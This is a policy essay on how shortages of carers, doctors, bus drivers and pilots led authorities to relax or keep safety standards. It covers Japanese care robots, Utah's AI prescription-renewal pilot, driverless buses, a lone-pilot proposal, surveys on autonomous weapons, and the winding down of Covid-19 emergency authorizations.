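The best-known research on care robots suggests that they do not lead to staff cuts. Eggleston and colleagues estimated the robots' effect using differences in subsidies between Japan's 47 prefectures. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because the homes that buy them are larger and more likely to have a human resources manager. From 2015 some prefectures paid about half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). In 2017 the number of robots that prefectures planned to subsidise ranged from zero to more than one per nursing home.

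If a prefecture's subsidies are unrelated to how hard it is to hire carers there, it is somewhat as if the subsidies were assigned at random. Differences in staffing between more and less generous prefectures should then come from the robots that homes bought because of the subsidy. The researchers found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labor markets, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

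By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. Managers were less likely to call staff retention a problem, although the fall in turnover was not statistically significant.

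These effects look too large to accept without question. A simple comparison gives only 3% to 8% more staff, and it is hard to see why buying bed sensors would lead a home to hire a dozen more part-timers. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that homes tend to buy robots when they can't find workers, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. But the survey counted people, not hours, so a home that split full-time jobs into part-time ones would seem to have added staff. The study does show fairly well that these early robots did not lead to mass replacement of carers.

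Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* presents the paper, published in a journal in August 2026, as guidance for other ageing societies. The paper still uses the 2017 survey data that Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) used in an earlier version. In that version, they also found that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly pay, perhaps because sensors reduced their night work.

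The 2017 survey provides little evidence about residents. A separate 2025 study by the same three economists, led by Lee, followed homes over time. Robot use was associated with less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure sores, but mobility robots were associated with more falls. Someone who walks to the toilet with a machine's help has more chances to fall than someone who stays in a wheelchair, and many people would rather walk, so this finding doesn't prove that the robots are dangerous. But it is a good reason to count falls, which the staffing exception does not require.

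### Wright's objection: more work, and better alternatives

The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots, and describes the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff soon gave up on a lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents. When Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, a worker had to stand next to it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. Paro, a robotic seal, also needed supervision because one resident kept trying to take off its fur. Wright concluded that the robots made more work for carers, and that Japan would do better to improve carers' pay and conditions and rely more on migrant workers.

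Other evidence supports him on lifting machines. In a government pilot in 40 nursing homes, described by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, workers said that non-wearable lifting machines took time to use, though they also reported greater safety. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, 87.6% agreed that such machines reduce physical strain. A machine can reduce strain and still slow the work. A new round of government trials tested lifting, bathing and training devices in 2026, with staff interviews planned for October.

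Wright's criticism applies less well to bed sensors, which he did not study in that home. The sensors save night staff from walking round to check on sleeping residents, and the ministry's trials suggest that this frees up some time. They are also by far the most common kind of care robot, so the claim that care robots add work is too broad.

He has a strong case on pay. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The government sets the prices that nursing homes can charge, so it is partly responsible for the low pay and the resulting shortage. In 2026 it funded a raise of up to 19,000 yen a month, or 6.3%, according to the health ministry's outline of that year's fee revision. Of this, 7,000 yen goes only to care workers whose employers are working on productivity or on cooperation with other providers.

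Immigration has eased the staff shortage less than it might have. Japan introduced a new visa for workers in care and other short-staffed fields in 2019, but many of the foreign nurses who had passed Japan's national nursing examination later left, citing language requirements and working conditions among their reasons. Eggleston and colleagues found that care homes with robots were more likely to have hired immigrants, though they found no sign that the robots were the cause. Homes therefore don't seem to treat robots and migrants as alternatives.

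Better pay would draw some people into care, but probably not enough to fill 600,000 jobs, because other employers are competing for the same shrinking workforce. Still, an ageing country doesn't have to lower its staffing minimum. South Korea, which is ageing even faster, raised its own in 2025, from one care worker for every 2.3 nursing-home residents to one for every 2.1.

### Places with nobody left to hire

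Parts of rural Japan may have no care homes at all unless homes can run with few staff. A 2026 law creates a new category of service for mountainous and depopulating areas, with staffing standards that fit local conditions. Most of the law takes effect in April 2027, according to Osaka City's summary. Looser standards already existed for some services to people living in their own homes, and 206 municipal insurers were using one version of them in April 2024. The new category extends looser standards to residential homes. The Cabinet Office describes plans that include easing the night-shift rules and the requirement for full-time managers and specialists.

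Necessity is a much stronger argument here than for a city home that can still recruit. If the only home in a valley closes, its residents have to move far from their families or manage without care, and a home with too few staff may well be better than either. But the plans relax the staffing rules based on where a home is, not on what equipment it has or how its residents are doing, and the Cabinet Office presentation calls for as few conditions as possible. A private home in Tokyo that wants 18 workers instead of 20 has to install sensors, run a three-month trial and report every year. Unless the detailed rules add similar requirements, a home in a shrinking village will be able to operate with fewer staff without doing any of that.

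## Shortages of doctors, drivers and pilots: where standards moved and where they held

Japan let some care homes run with fewer staff because it could not find enough carers. Shortages of doctors, bus drivers and airline pilots have led to quite different decisions. Utah set aside licensing rules so that an AI system could renew prescriptions. Japan allowed driverless buses, but mostly on short, slow routes. Europe's aviation regulator studied a plan to leave one airline pilot alone at the controls for part of a flight, and did not accept it.

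### Utah's prescription trial

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic to renew a prescription. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system checks a database of dispensed prescriptions, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

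A 2024 state law makes this possible by letting officials suspend a rule for one company for a limited time. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 for an initial 12 months. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorize renewals. It made a similar promise to the doctors whose names appear on those renewals, provided they do no more than lend their names. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office says that these doctors are accountable and that their licensing standards have not changed. This is hard to reconcile with the signed terms, because the state has agreed not to discipline the doctors for relying on the AI, although patients can still sue them.

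The original list has 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. It excludes injections and controlled substances. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

Doctors' supervision decreases in three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
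2. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step, so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance. This was an improvement, because under the old rule, 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure pills could have allowed blood thinners to advance. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would only show that the rate of serious errors is probably below about 1.2%.

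#### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had accepted 97% of the recommendations. The 97% figure is too generous, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

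If neither doctor would approve 3% of the AI's renewals as they stood, 30 in every 1,000 would be affected. In the final stage, doctors checking 5–10% of renewals at random would see about two or three of those 30. Most would probably do little harm. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But a doctor was still approving every renewal then, so the lack of incidents can't show how safe the AI would be without that review. Outside testers had also found ways someone might manipulate the AI.

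The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. State officials seem less eager to make it less cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes them as saying "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

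#### Who pays, and who objected

Utah kept patients' right to sue, unlike Congress when it shielded the makers of emergency medical products. Doctronic's terms of service included a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office objected to both and proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for the trial's renewals. The office now prohibits companies in these trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and they must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves.

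The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. In April it urged the state to suspend the trial immediately, arguing that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. Officials refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), they pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office. In June the 163,000-member American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

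A state can't waive federal law, so the FDA could still object that the software is an unapproved medical device. But the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Is the alternative really no doctor?

Doctronic's proposal to the state relied heavily on the shortage. In 24 of Utah's 29 counties, at least part of the county lacks enough primary care doctors, and some counties have none. The company and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medication as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including being unable to afford it, and faster renewals don't address the rest.

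Patients also have more alternatives than the argument implies. Doctronic itself sells video visits with a licensed doctor for $39, and told the state that it had more than 100 doctors in Utah. A Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. So for someone with internet access, the AI may replace a $39 call. It helps a patient much more if they can't afford the call or would let the prescription lapse rather than arrange one.

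The Utah office made a more careful version of the argument when it considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' full medical records. It noted that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew drugs without those records, and that doctors in ordinary clinics approve queues of requests with little individual review. This is a fair answer to the medical board, whose letter describes the care a refill ought to get. But the office admitted that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old records also help most with long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's system mostly deals with.

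The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records but need not require it. One reason it gave was that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need regular laboratory tests. But the signed list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and in the same memorandum the office gives kidney tests for patients on metformin and thyroid tests as examples of what full records can contribute. The list is therefore a weaker safeguard than the office assumed.

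#### The federal case for AI in rural medicine

Federal officials make the shortage argument nationally. Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, argued in early 2026 that AI avatars were the best way to help some rural communities. States may use the $50 billion rural health fund that Congress created in 2025 to help providers adopt AI, among other technologies. A federal research agency is also funding the development of AI agents to manage heart disease.

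Avatars can give advice at three in the morning, in many languages, to people who live hours from a clinic. They can't draw blood, set a bone or deliver a baby, so a county without a doctor will still need one. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides include another objection from people the Utah office consulted, that AI could come between patients and the providers they trust and that rural health systems could find the transition difficult. A small clinic depends on income from routine visits. If an app takes those visits, the clinic may close, leaving its patients with nowhere to go for anything the app can't do.

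Utah's trial could help to settle this but has not yet. About three months in, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. The waiver also isn't aimed at the shortage, since it covers any Utah resident with an eligible prescription, including someone in Salt Lake City who already has a doctor. Japan's staffing exception for care homes has the same gap.

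### Japan's driverless buses

The Japanese bus industry estimates it will be short about 36,000 drivers by 2030. Kongo Bus, which served several towns near Osaka, closed all its routes in December 2023, partly because it couldn't find enough drivers.

Since April 2023, Japanese law has allowed vehicles to carry passengers without a driver under fixed conditions, such as a set route, a top speed and acceptable weather. A service needs two permissions. The transport ministry examines the vehicle under guidelines that call for it to avoid injuries that a competent and careful driver could foresee and prevent. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, then examines the operation. Somebody must monitor the vehicle, on board or remotely, and be ready to respond to a crash or breakdown. The commission must also find that the service would benefit local residents, but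 this is an additional requirement and doesn't excuse a less safe vehicle.

The first service, in the town of Eiheiji, shows how operators meet such a demanding test. Seven-seat electric carts follow a buried guide line for about two kilometres along a former railway, which they share with walkers and cyclists. Their top speed is 12 kilometres an hour. With moderately firm braking, a cart at that speed stops in about two metres, compared with about 20 metres for a bus at 40 kilometres an hour. One person can watch three carts remotely.

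In October 2023 a cart bumped into a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped until March 2024 because engineers had to retrain the software to recognise riderless bicycles more reliably. The suspension suggests that the authorities did not treat the driver shortage as a reason to tolerate known faults.

Later services have been more ambitious. In Matsuyama, a driverless bus began running about 800 metres between a railway station and a port in late 2024. In Hitachi, a larger bus received permission to run on about six kilometres of bus-only road, again on a former railway, at up to 40 kilometres an hour. The government wanted about 50 driverless services by fiscal 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal 2027. By spring 2025 fewer than a dozen places had approval. The ministry had subsidised about 100 projects the previous year, but most were trials with staff on board.

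Japan therefore made the task easier and kept the safety requirement. As a result, the buses solve only a small part of the problem. A cart on a two-kilometre path can't replace a network like Kongo's, and a bus with an attendant on board needs as many staff as before, though the attendant may not need a bus driver's licence. The shortage eases only when one person can look after several vehicles, as in Eiheiji, and those vehicles run on roads that people need to use.

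### One pilot during the cruise

Long-haul airliners usually carry three or four pilots, so that some can sleep while two stay in the cockpit. Manufacturers including Airbus proposed "extended minimum crew operations", in which the aircraft would carry two pilots, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study on whether letting one pilot fly while the other rests could be as safe as current practice. In June 2025 it concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with today's cockpits. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off without anyone noticing, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes and no good way to take a toilet break. In an emergency, the resting pilot might need several minutes to wake up properly and understand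 the situation. EASA then turned to how better cockpit technology could support two pilots.

A Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024 shows why airliners carry a second pilot. The co-pilot fainted while the captain was in the toilet, and the aircraft, with 205 people on board, flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The autopilot held it steady until the captain got back in, and the flight diverted safely. The automation worked, as supporters of the proposal could fairly point out, but the captain was awake and a few metres away, and nothing else went wrong in that time.

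Equal safety is also very hard to prove when the existing service is so safe. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million airline flights in 2024, or roughly one in six million. To show with 95% confidence that a new arrangement is at least as safe, airlines would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. Waymo could point to fewer injuries, but airlines have few minor crashes to count. The case for a lone pilot therefore has to rely on simulators, analysis and data on incidents short of a crash.

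#### Why the pilot shortage did not carry the day

Boeing forecasts that airlines will need to hire about 660,000 new pilots over 20 years, many of them to replace retirees. This doesn't show that there will be a shortage. Pilot unions in Europe and the United States argued that the real motive for flying with fewer pilots was to save money, and campaigned to keep two pilots in the cockpit at all times.

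The proposal was also poorly suited to the pilot shortage. In the United States, airlines struggled most to find pilots for short regional flights, and some small cities lost air service. Those flights already carry only two pilots and spend little time cruising, so letting one pilot rest would not reduce the number needed. The proposal would instead save pilots on long-haul routes, where large airlines offer the best-paid jobs in the profession and can usually fill them.

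Airlines also had other remedies. In 2022 the US carrier Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own academy with 750 hours of flying experience instead of the usual 1,500. The Federal Aviation Administration refused and called the argument from a pilot shortage overly simplistic. Several regional airlines raised starting pay by more than half that year. Higher pay draws people into training, and while they gain experience an airline can cut flights, which harms passengers much less than running out of heart medication harms patients.

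### What separates the cases

| | Without the system | Harm from one failure | Choice of those at risk | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah prescriptions | A doctor, a video call, a short refill or a lapsed prescription | Usually one patient | Patients consent and can ask for a doctor | The licensing division; the medical board only advises |
| Japanese buses | Sometimes no bus | A few passengers or passers-by, at low speed | Passengers choose; walkers and cyclists do not | The transport ministry and the public safety commission |
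| One pilot in the cruise | Two pilots in the cockpit and a very safe flight | Possibly everyone on board | Passengers buy a ticket but don't choose the crew | EASA and national regulators |

In all three cases the authorities asked roughly the same question, whether the system would be about as safe as existing practice, but they chose very different baselines. Utah's officials compared the AI with several ways of renewing a prescription, including hurried ones. Japan's ministry used a careful driver, even for places where the alternative might be no bus. EASA used the two-pilot cockpit. If it had reasoned as Utah did, it could have compared a rested lone pilot with two tired ones on a night flight, and the proposal would have looked better.

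Some of the difference is justified because one failure can harm more people on an airliner than in prescription renewal. A wrong renewal usually affects one patient, and doctors can correct the system before it handles the next thousand. A crash can kill 300 people before anyone learns of the problem. The contrast is weaker for software faults, because one fault can affect many patients. If an update made Doctronic's system overlook a dangerous drug combination, the system could repeat the mistake for every patient who takes both drugs, and in the final stage a month might pass before a doctor reviewed one of those cases.

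Whether people chose to accept the risk explains less about where standards moved. Utah's patients agree to use the AI, but most can't judge whether it has asked the right questions. Walkers and cyclists in Eiheiji haven't agreed to anything, and the vehicles' low speed protects them better than asking for their consent would. Air passengers could in theory avoid an airline that flies with one pilot in the cockpit, but few know how many pilots are on board.

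The power to refuse probably explains these outcomes better than the severity of the shortages does, though three cases can't prove it. Pilots had strong unions and doctors are well organized too, but the doctors objected after Utah had launched its trial, and the medical board could only advise. The office that arranged the trial has a legal mandate to foster innovation as well as to protect the public, and the licensing division that had to agree belongs to the same state department. EASA's main task is safety, and it examined the pilots' case before any airline could fly that way.

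Utah's next step also had little to do with urgent need. In autumn 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to use AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne creams, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. The company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, justified the service by arguing that people would otherwise go without care. Necessity is a poor argument for it, because mild acne rarely causes serious harm while someone waits for an appointment. The low risk of the creams is a better argument, and it would apply equally in a state with plenty of doctors.

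## How need changes what the public accepts

Companies and officials who plead necessity usually need the public to agree, or at least not to object. Political scientists have tested how well the plea works, mostly by asking people about autonomous weapons and varying what respondents read about threats, rivals or errors. These newer experiments vary the need for the same machine or the alternative to it, whereas Starr and Fischhoff compared different activities.

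### Weapons that protect troops

About 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013). Her question gave no reason for wanting such weapons. A 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in *Research & Politics* gave some participants reasons. He used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. Some answered a plain question, while others first read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops, that they worked better than other weapons, or that they worked no better.

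When the question described no scenario, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Horowitz's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* summarises the other results as showing that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, in any of several senses. The size of the increase is harder to determine. Carpenter reported that 50% remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable scenarios, but that figure and the 48% probably come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect.

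When Horowitz presented survey results at a United Nations meeting in 2015, the philosopher Peter Asaro objected that the questions mixed views on autonomous weapons with the desire to protect soldiers. In *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, he argued that people who want to protect their soldiers will say yes to almost anything that does so, whatever they think of autonomous weapons. His objection is fair if a survey aims to measure views on autonomy alone. But anyone who argues in a real war that such weapons are necessary also combines the two, so the results are still useful for predicting how the public would respond.

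### Persuasion or conscience

The argument became heated because it has legal consequences. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of the public conscience", and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite public opposition as evidence that the weapons violate it. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to make that claim, because the opposition depends on context.

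Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that leading questions can get people to say almost anything. She wrote that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons and none involved dead civilians or a malfunctioning machine, although people in her own survey had raised such fears without prompting. She thought he had measured when people set their morals aside for practical reasons, and that a conscience is supposed to resist such reasons. In her survey, most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their own side's forces, and hardly any gave a humanitarian reason.

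Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answer to a plain question may be a passing reaction, and in practice politicians and campaigners shape what people think. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons, and he strongly suspected that such scenarios would increase the opposition.

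Horowitz and Carpenter agree that a claim of need changes some people's minds. Carpenter is right that the experiment can't show where opinion would settle after a real debate, in which one side talks about soldiers' lives and the other shows pictures of a bombed market. But in the first weeks of an emergency, the public often hears only the government's case, so Horowitz's one-sided scenarios are a reasonable model of that period.

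### When rivals are building them

In August 2018 the think tank Brookings asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be if adversaries were already developing them.

| | No mention of adversaries | Adversaries already developing them |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 45% |
| No | 39% | 25% |
| Unsure | 32% | 30% |

The undecided share barely moved, so on balance the gain came from people who had said no. Horowitz told an audience at Colgate University that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The Brookings figures show a weaker effect, since more than half of respondents still did not say yes. The poll is also old, and "AI for warfare" covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets.

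*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans, some of whom were told that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised support for the weapons whether those countries were rivals or allies. A rival's weapon makes it more dangerous to go without one, so people who support the weapon for that reason may be applying the same rule as before to a more dangerous alternative. An ally's weapon creates no such danger, but perhaps people take it as a sign that the weapons work or that decent countries use them. The news about competitors did not reduce support for global limits on military AI, so at least some people seem to want their country to keep up and also want every country to stop.

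### When the human alternative makes more mistakes

In the most informative experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023, *Algorithmic Aversion?*) asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone flown remotely by a human pilot or an autonomous drone that picks its own target. Different groups read different information about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents.

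| What the group read about errors | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones are equally likely to misidentify civilians | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat more likely to | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much more likely to | about 66% |

The last three percentages are approximate because they come from the reported odds ratios. The difference between the bottom two rows could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the change comes from learning that the machine is slightly better than the pilot, and a bigger advantage adds little. About a third of people still wanted the human pilot even when he was much more likely to kill civilians.

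The initial aversion comes partly from a belief that autonomous drones perform worse. In a separate sample, 300 people who had read nothing about errors guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentification and the piloted one 37%. But people who thought the risks were equal also tended to prefer the pilot, so most respondents seem to accept the autonomous drone only if they expect it to perform better than the piloted one.

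Information about liability made no detectable difference. People who read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians were no more favorable to the autonomous drone than those who read only that the risks were equal. The single sentence about accountability may not have convinced them. In another sample, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

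Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which the Peace Research Center Prague summarises. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, they found that information about errors moved opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. On this evidence, proof that a machine makes fewer mistakes persuades people more than a change of enemy does.

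Respondents in these experiments received the error rates as facts. In a real emergency such rates are rarely known, so a government could get the same increase in support by announcing a low rate that it can't prove.

### Which objections give way

Some people object to autonomous weapons because they expect them to kill the wrong people, and others because they think no machine should decide to kill anyone. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) distinguishes these reasons from how strongly someone holds the view as a moral conviction, which gives four kinds of reasoning. Its two national surveys found that moral conviction is common, that opponents differ in their reasons, and that some attitudes depend on results, especially whether civilians are protected. Someone with a strong moral conviction can therefore still be open to evidence. A person who cares most about civilians might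 come to demand autonomous weapons if they proved more accurate, but greater accuracy would not address the objection that no machine should decide to kill.

Agreement with the principle also turns out to be a poor guide to what people accept. In early 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The mildest was analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, and this had the least support in every country. The same people said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. These are the averages for six of the countries:

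| | Machines should never decide (agreement) | Satellite images | Destroying enemy units without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.08 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.04 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.22 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.40 | 5.06 |

The midpoint is 4, so only the British average was against the autonomous system. Anyone who agreed with the first column and meant it literally should have given the last one a 1, but many people probably scored it higher. One likely reason is that the last question describes a defensive system and enemy units on a battlefield, which suggests a need, and mentions nobody else who could get hurt. An offensive weapon in a city would presumably score lower.

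People more exposed to danger do not always show more support for autonomous systems. Finland has a long border with Russia, but Finns were less supportive of the autonomous system than Spaniards were. This comparison is rough because people in different countries may use a seven-point scale differently. Within Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI in general.

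Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Each extra point on their scale of perceived AI risks was associated with 0.10 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.45 for each extra point of perceived benefits. They suggest that some people may think their own army must have a technology if it is dangerous, which would mean that competitive pressure affects public opinion. But this is a correlation from a single survey. People who follow AI closely may see both more risks and more benefits in it, and some respondents may tend to pick high numbers. Greater confidence in the international order was also associated with more support, again by 0.10 points and contrary to the researchers' prediction.

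### Cars, surgery and a pandemic

There is less evidence on civilian machines, and most of it compares a machine with a human who is available. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite research on medical diagnosis which found that patients prefer a doctor's advice to an algorithm's because they think the algorithm will overlook what is unusual about them. Someone in a Utah county without a doctor could well answer differently, because the choice there may be between the algorithm and a lapsed prescription.

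Covid-19 provided a rough natural test of whether an emergency changes what people accept. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about driverless cars, autonomous surgery, weapons and cyber defence. They found little sign that the pandemic had made people more willing to adopt autonomous technology, and opposition to the military uses grew slightly. This counts against the idea that an emergency makes people more accepting of machines in general. But the pandemic did little to increase the need for robot surgeons or autonomous weapons, so the surveys are little guide to how people would have viewed machines that helped with it.

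In the same surveys, people who used ride-hailing apps, and so already let strangers drive them, were more positive about driverless cars, which suggests that habits affect acceptance. If that holds elsewhere, an elderly villager who gave up driving years ago may accept a driverless bus more easily than a commuter would accept a driverless car. People were also more willing to support AI for society than to have it applied directly to their own lives.

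### Who answers and who decides

That last gap is a problem for all the weapons surveys, because most respondents would never be near the weapon. In the Boko Haram scenario, Americans chose a drone for a village in Nigeria. The villagers and the troops the strike was meant to keep out of danger might have ranked the options differently. Carpenter found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more than the general public did, with the highest opposition among active-duty troops. That finding is shaky because an ordinary national survey includes few active-duty troops, but it weakens the case for defending the weapons on soldiers' behalf. Jungherr and colleagues also did not survey people in active war zones such as Ukraine, where both the need for autonomous drones and the danger from them are real.

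Governments also don't have to follow the polls. In December 2020, 62% of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll. In an earlier round, majorities opposed the weapons in Russia (59%), the United Kingdom (54%) and the United States (52%), all of which had worked against a ban (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Russian opinion may have changed since then, but by July 2026 Russian forces were using drones that select their own final targets in Ukrainian cities.

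## Whether standards rise again afterwards

Once an emergency passes, a relaxed standard can have three outcomes, all of which have followed Covid-19 authorizations. The authority may restore the old standard and withdraw any system that fails it. The exception may become permanent, either because someone writes it into the ordinary rules or because nobody ends it. Or the system may improve until it meets the old standard, as the intensive-care software CLEWICU did for one of its two predictions.

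### The slow end of the Covid-19 authorizations

The FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices during the epidemic. By April 2023 it had authorized more than 950 devices for emergency use and issued 28 policies, in many of which it promised not to enforce particular rules. In a webinar, FDA's *COVID-19 Transition Policy for Devices, Final Guidances* (2023), its officials explained how the authorizations and policies would end.

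Most of the non-enforcement policies depended on the public health emergency, which the health secretary had to renew every 90 days. The emergency expired on 11 May 2023, and those policies lapsed 180 days later, in November. The EUAs continued because they rested on separate declarations with no expiry date. Two months before the emergency expired, the health department had amended the finding that supported those declarations so that a "significant potential" for an emergency was enough.

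On 29 June 2026 the US health secretary determined that the need for COVID-19 emergency use authorizations had ended. The authorizations for devices are due to lapse on 26 December 2026, three years and seven months after the public health emergency ended, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. Those for drugs and vaccines last until 29 June 2027, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026).

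MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations* summarises the department's reasons: ordinary products were widely available, people relied less on emergency ones, and manufacturers had had years to prepare. All of this was probably true well before 2026. The FDA gave a Covid-19 test ordinary marketing authorization as early as March 2021, and its list of such tests has 38 entries dated 2024 or earlier. The agency was still free to leave the emergency authorizations in place.

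The relaxations that someone had to end lasted three years longer than those that expired automatically in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups covered different products. Automatic expiry also didn't restore every old rule. The FDA planned to replace its emergency policies for thermometers, face masks and remote patient monitors with new ones.

### How many products met the ordinary standard

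The transition rules give a manufacturer 180 days' notice before its authorization lapses. To keep selling after that, the manufacturer must submit an ordinary application, and the FDA must accept it for review before the lapse. The FDA then "does not intend to object" to sales until it decides. Sales must stop if the FDA refuses the product, or if the company withdraws the application or fails to answer questions.

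The FDA can accept an application for review without finding that the product works, so a test could be on sale in early 2027 with neither an emergency authorization nor an ordinary one. The FDA made a similar promise to sellers of antibody tests in March 2020, with bad results. This time, though, it will have an application to examine and, in most cases, years of experience with the product.

The rules for devices already in use depend on the danger they pose. People can keep using masks until they expire. A hospital can keep an infusion pump if the manufacturer supplies a label stating that the FDA has not approved the pump. The hospital must stop using an unapproved ventilator unless the manufacturer upgrades it to an approved version.

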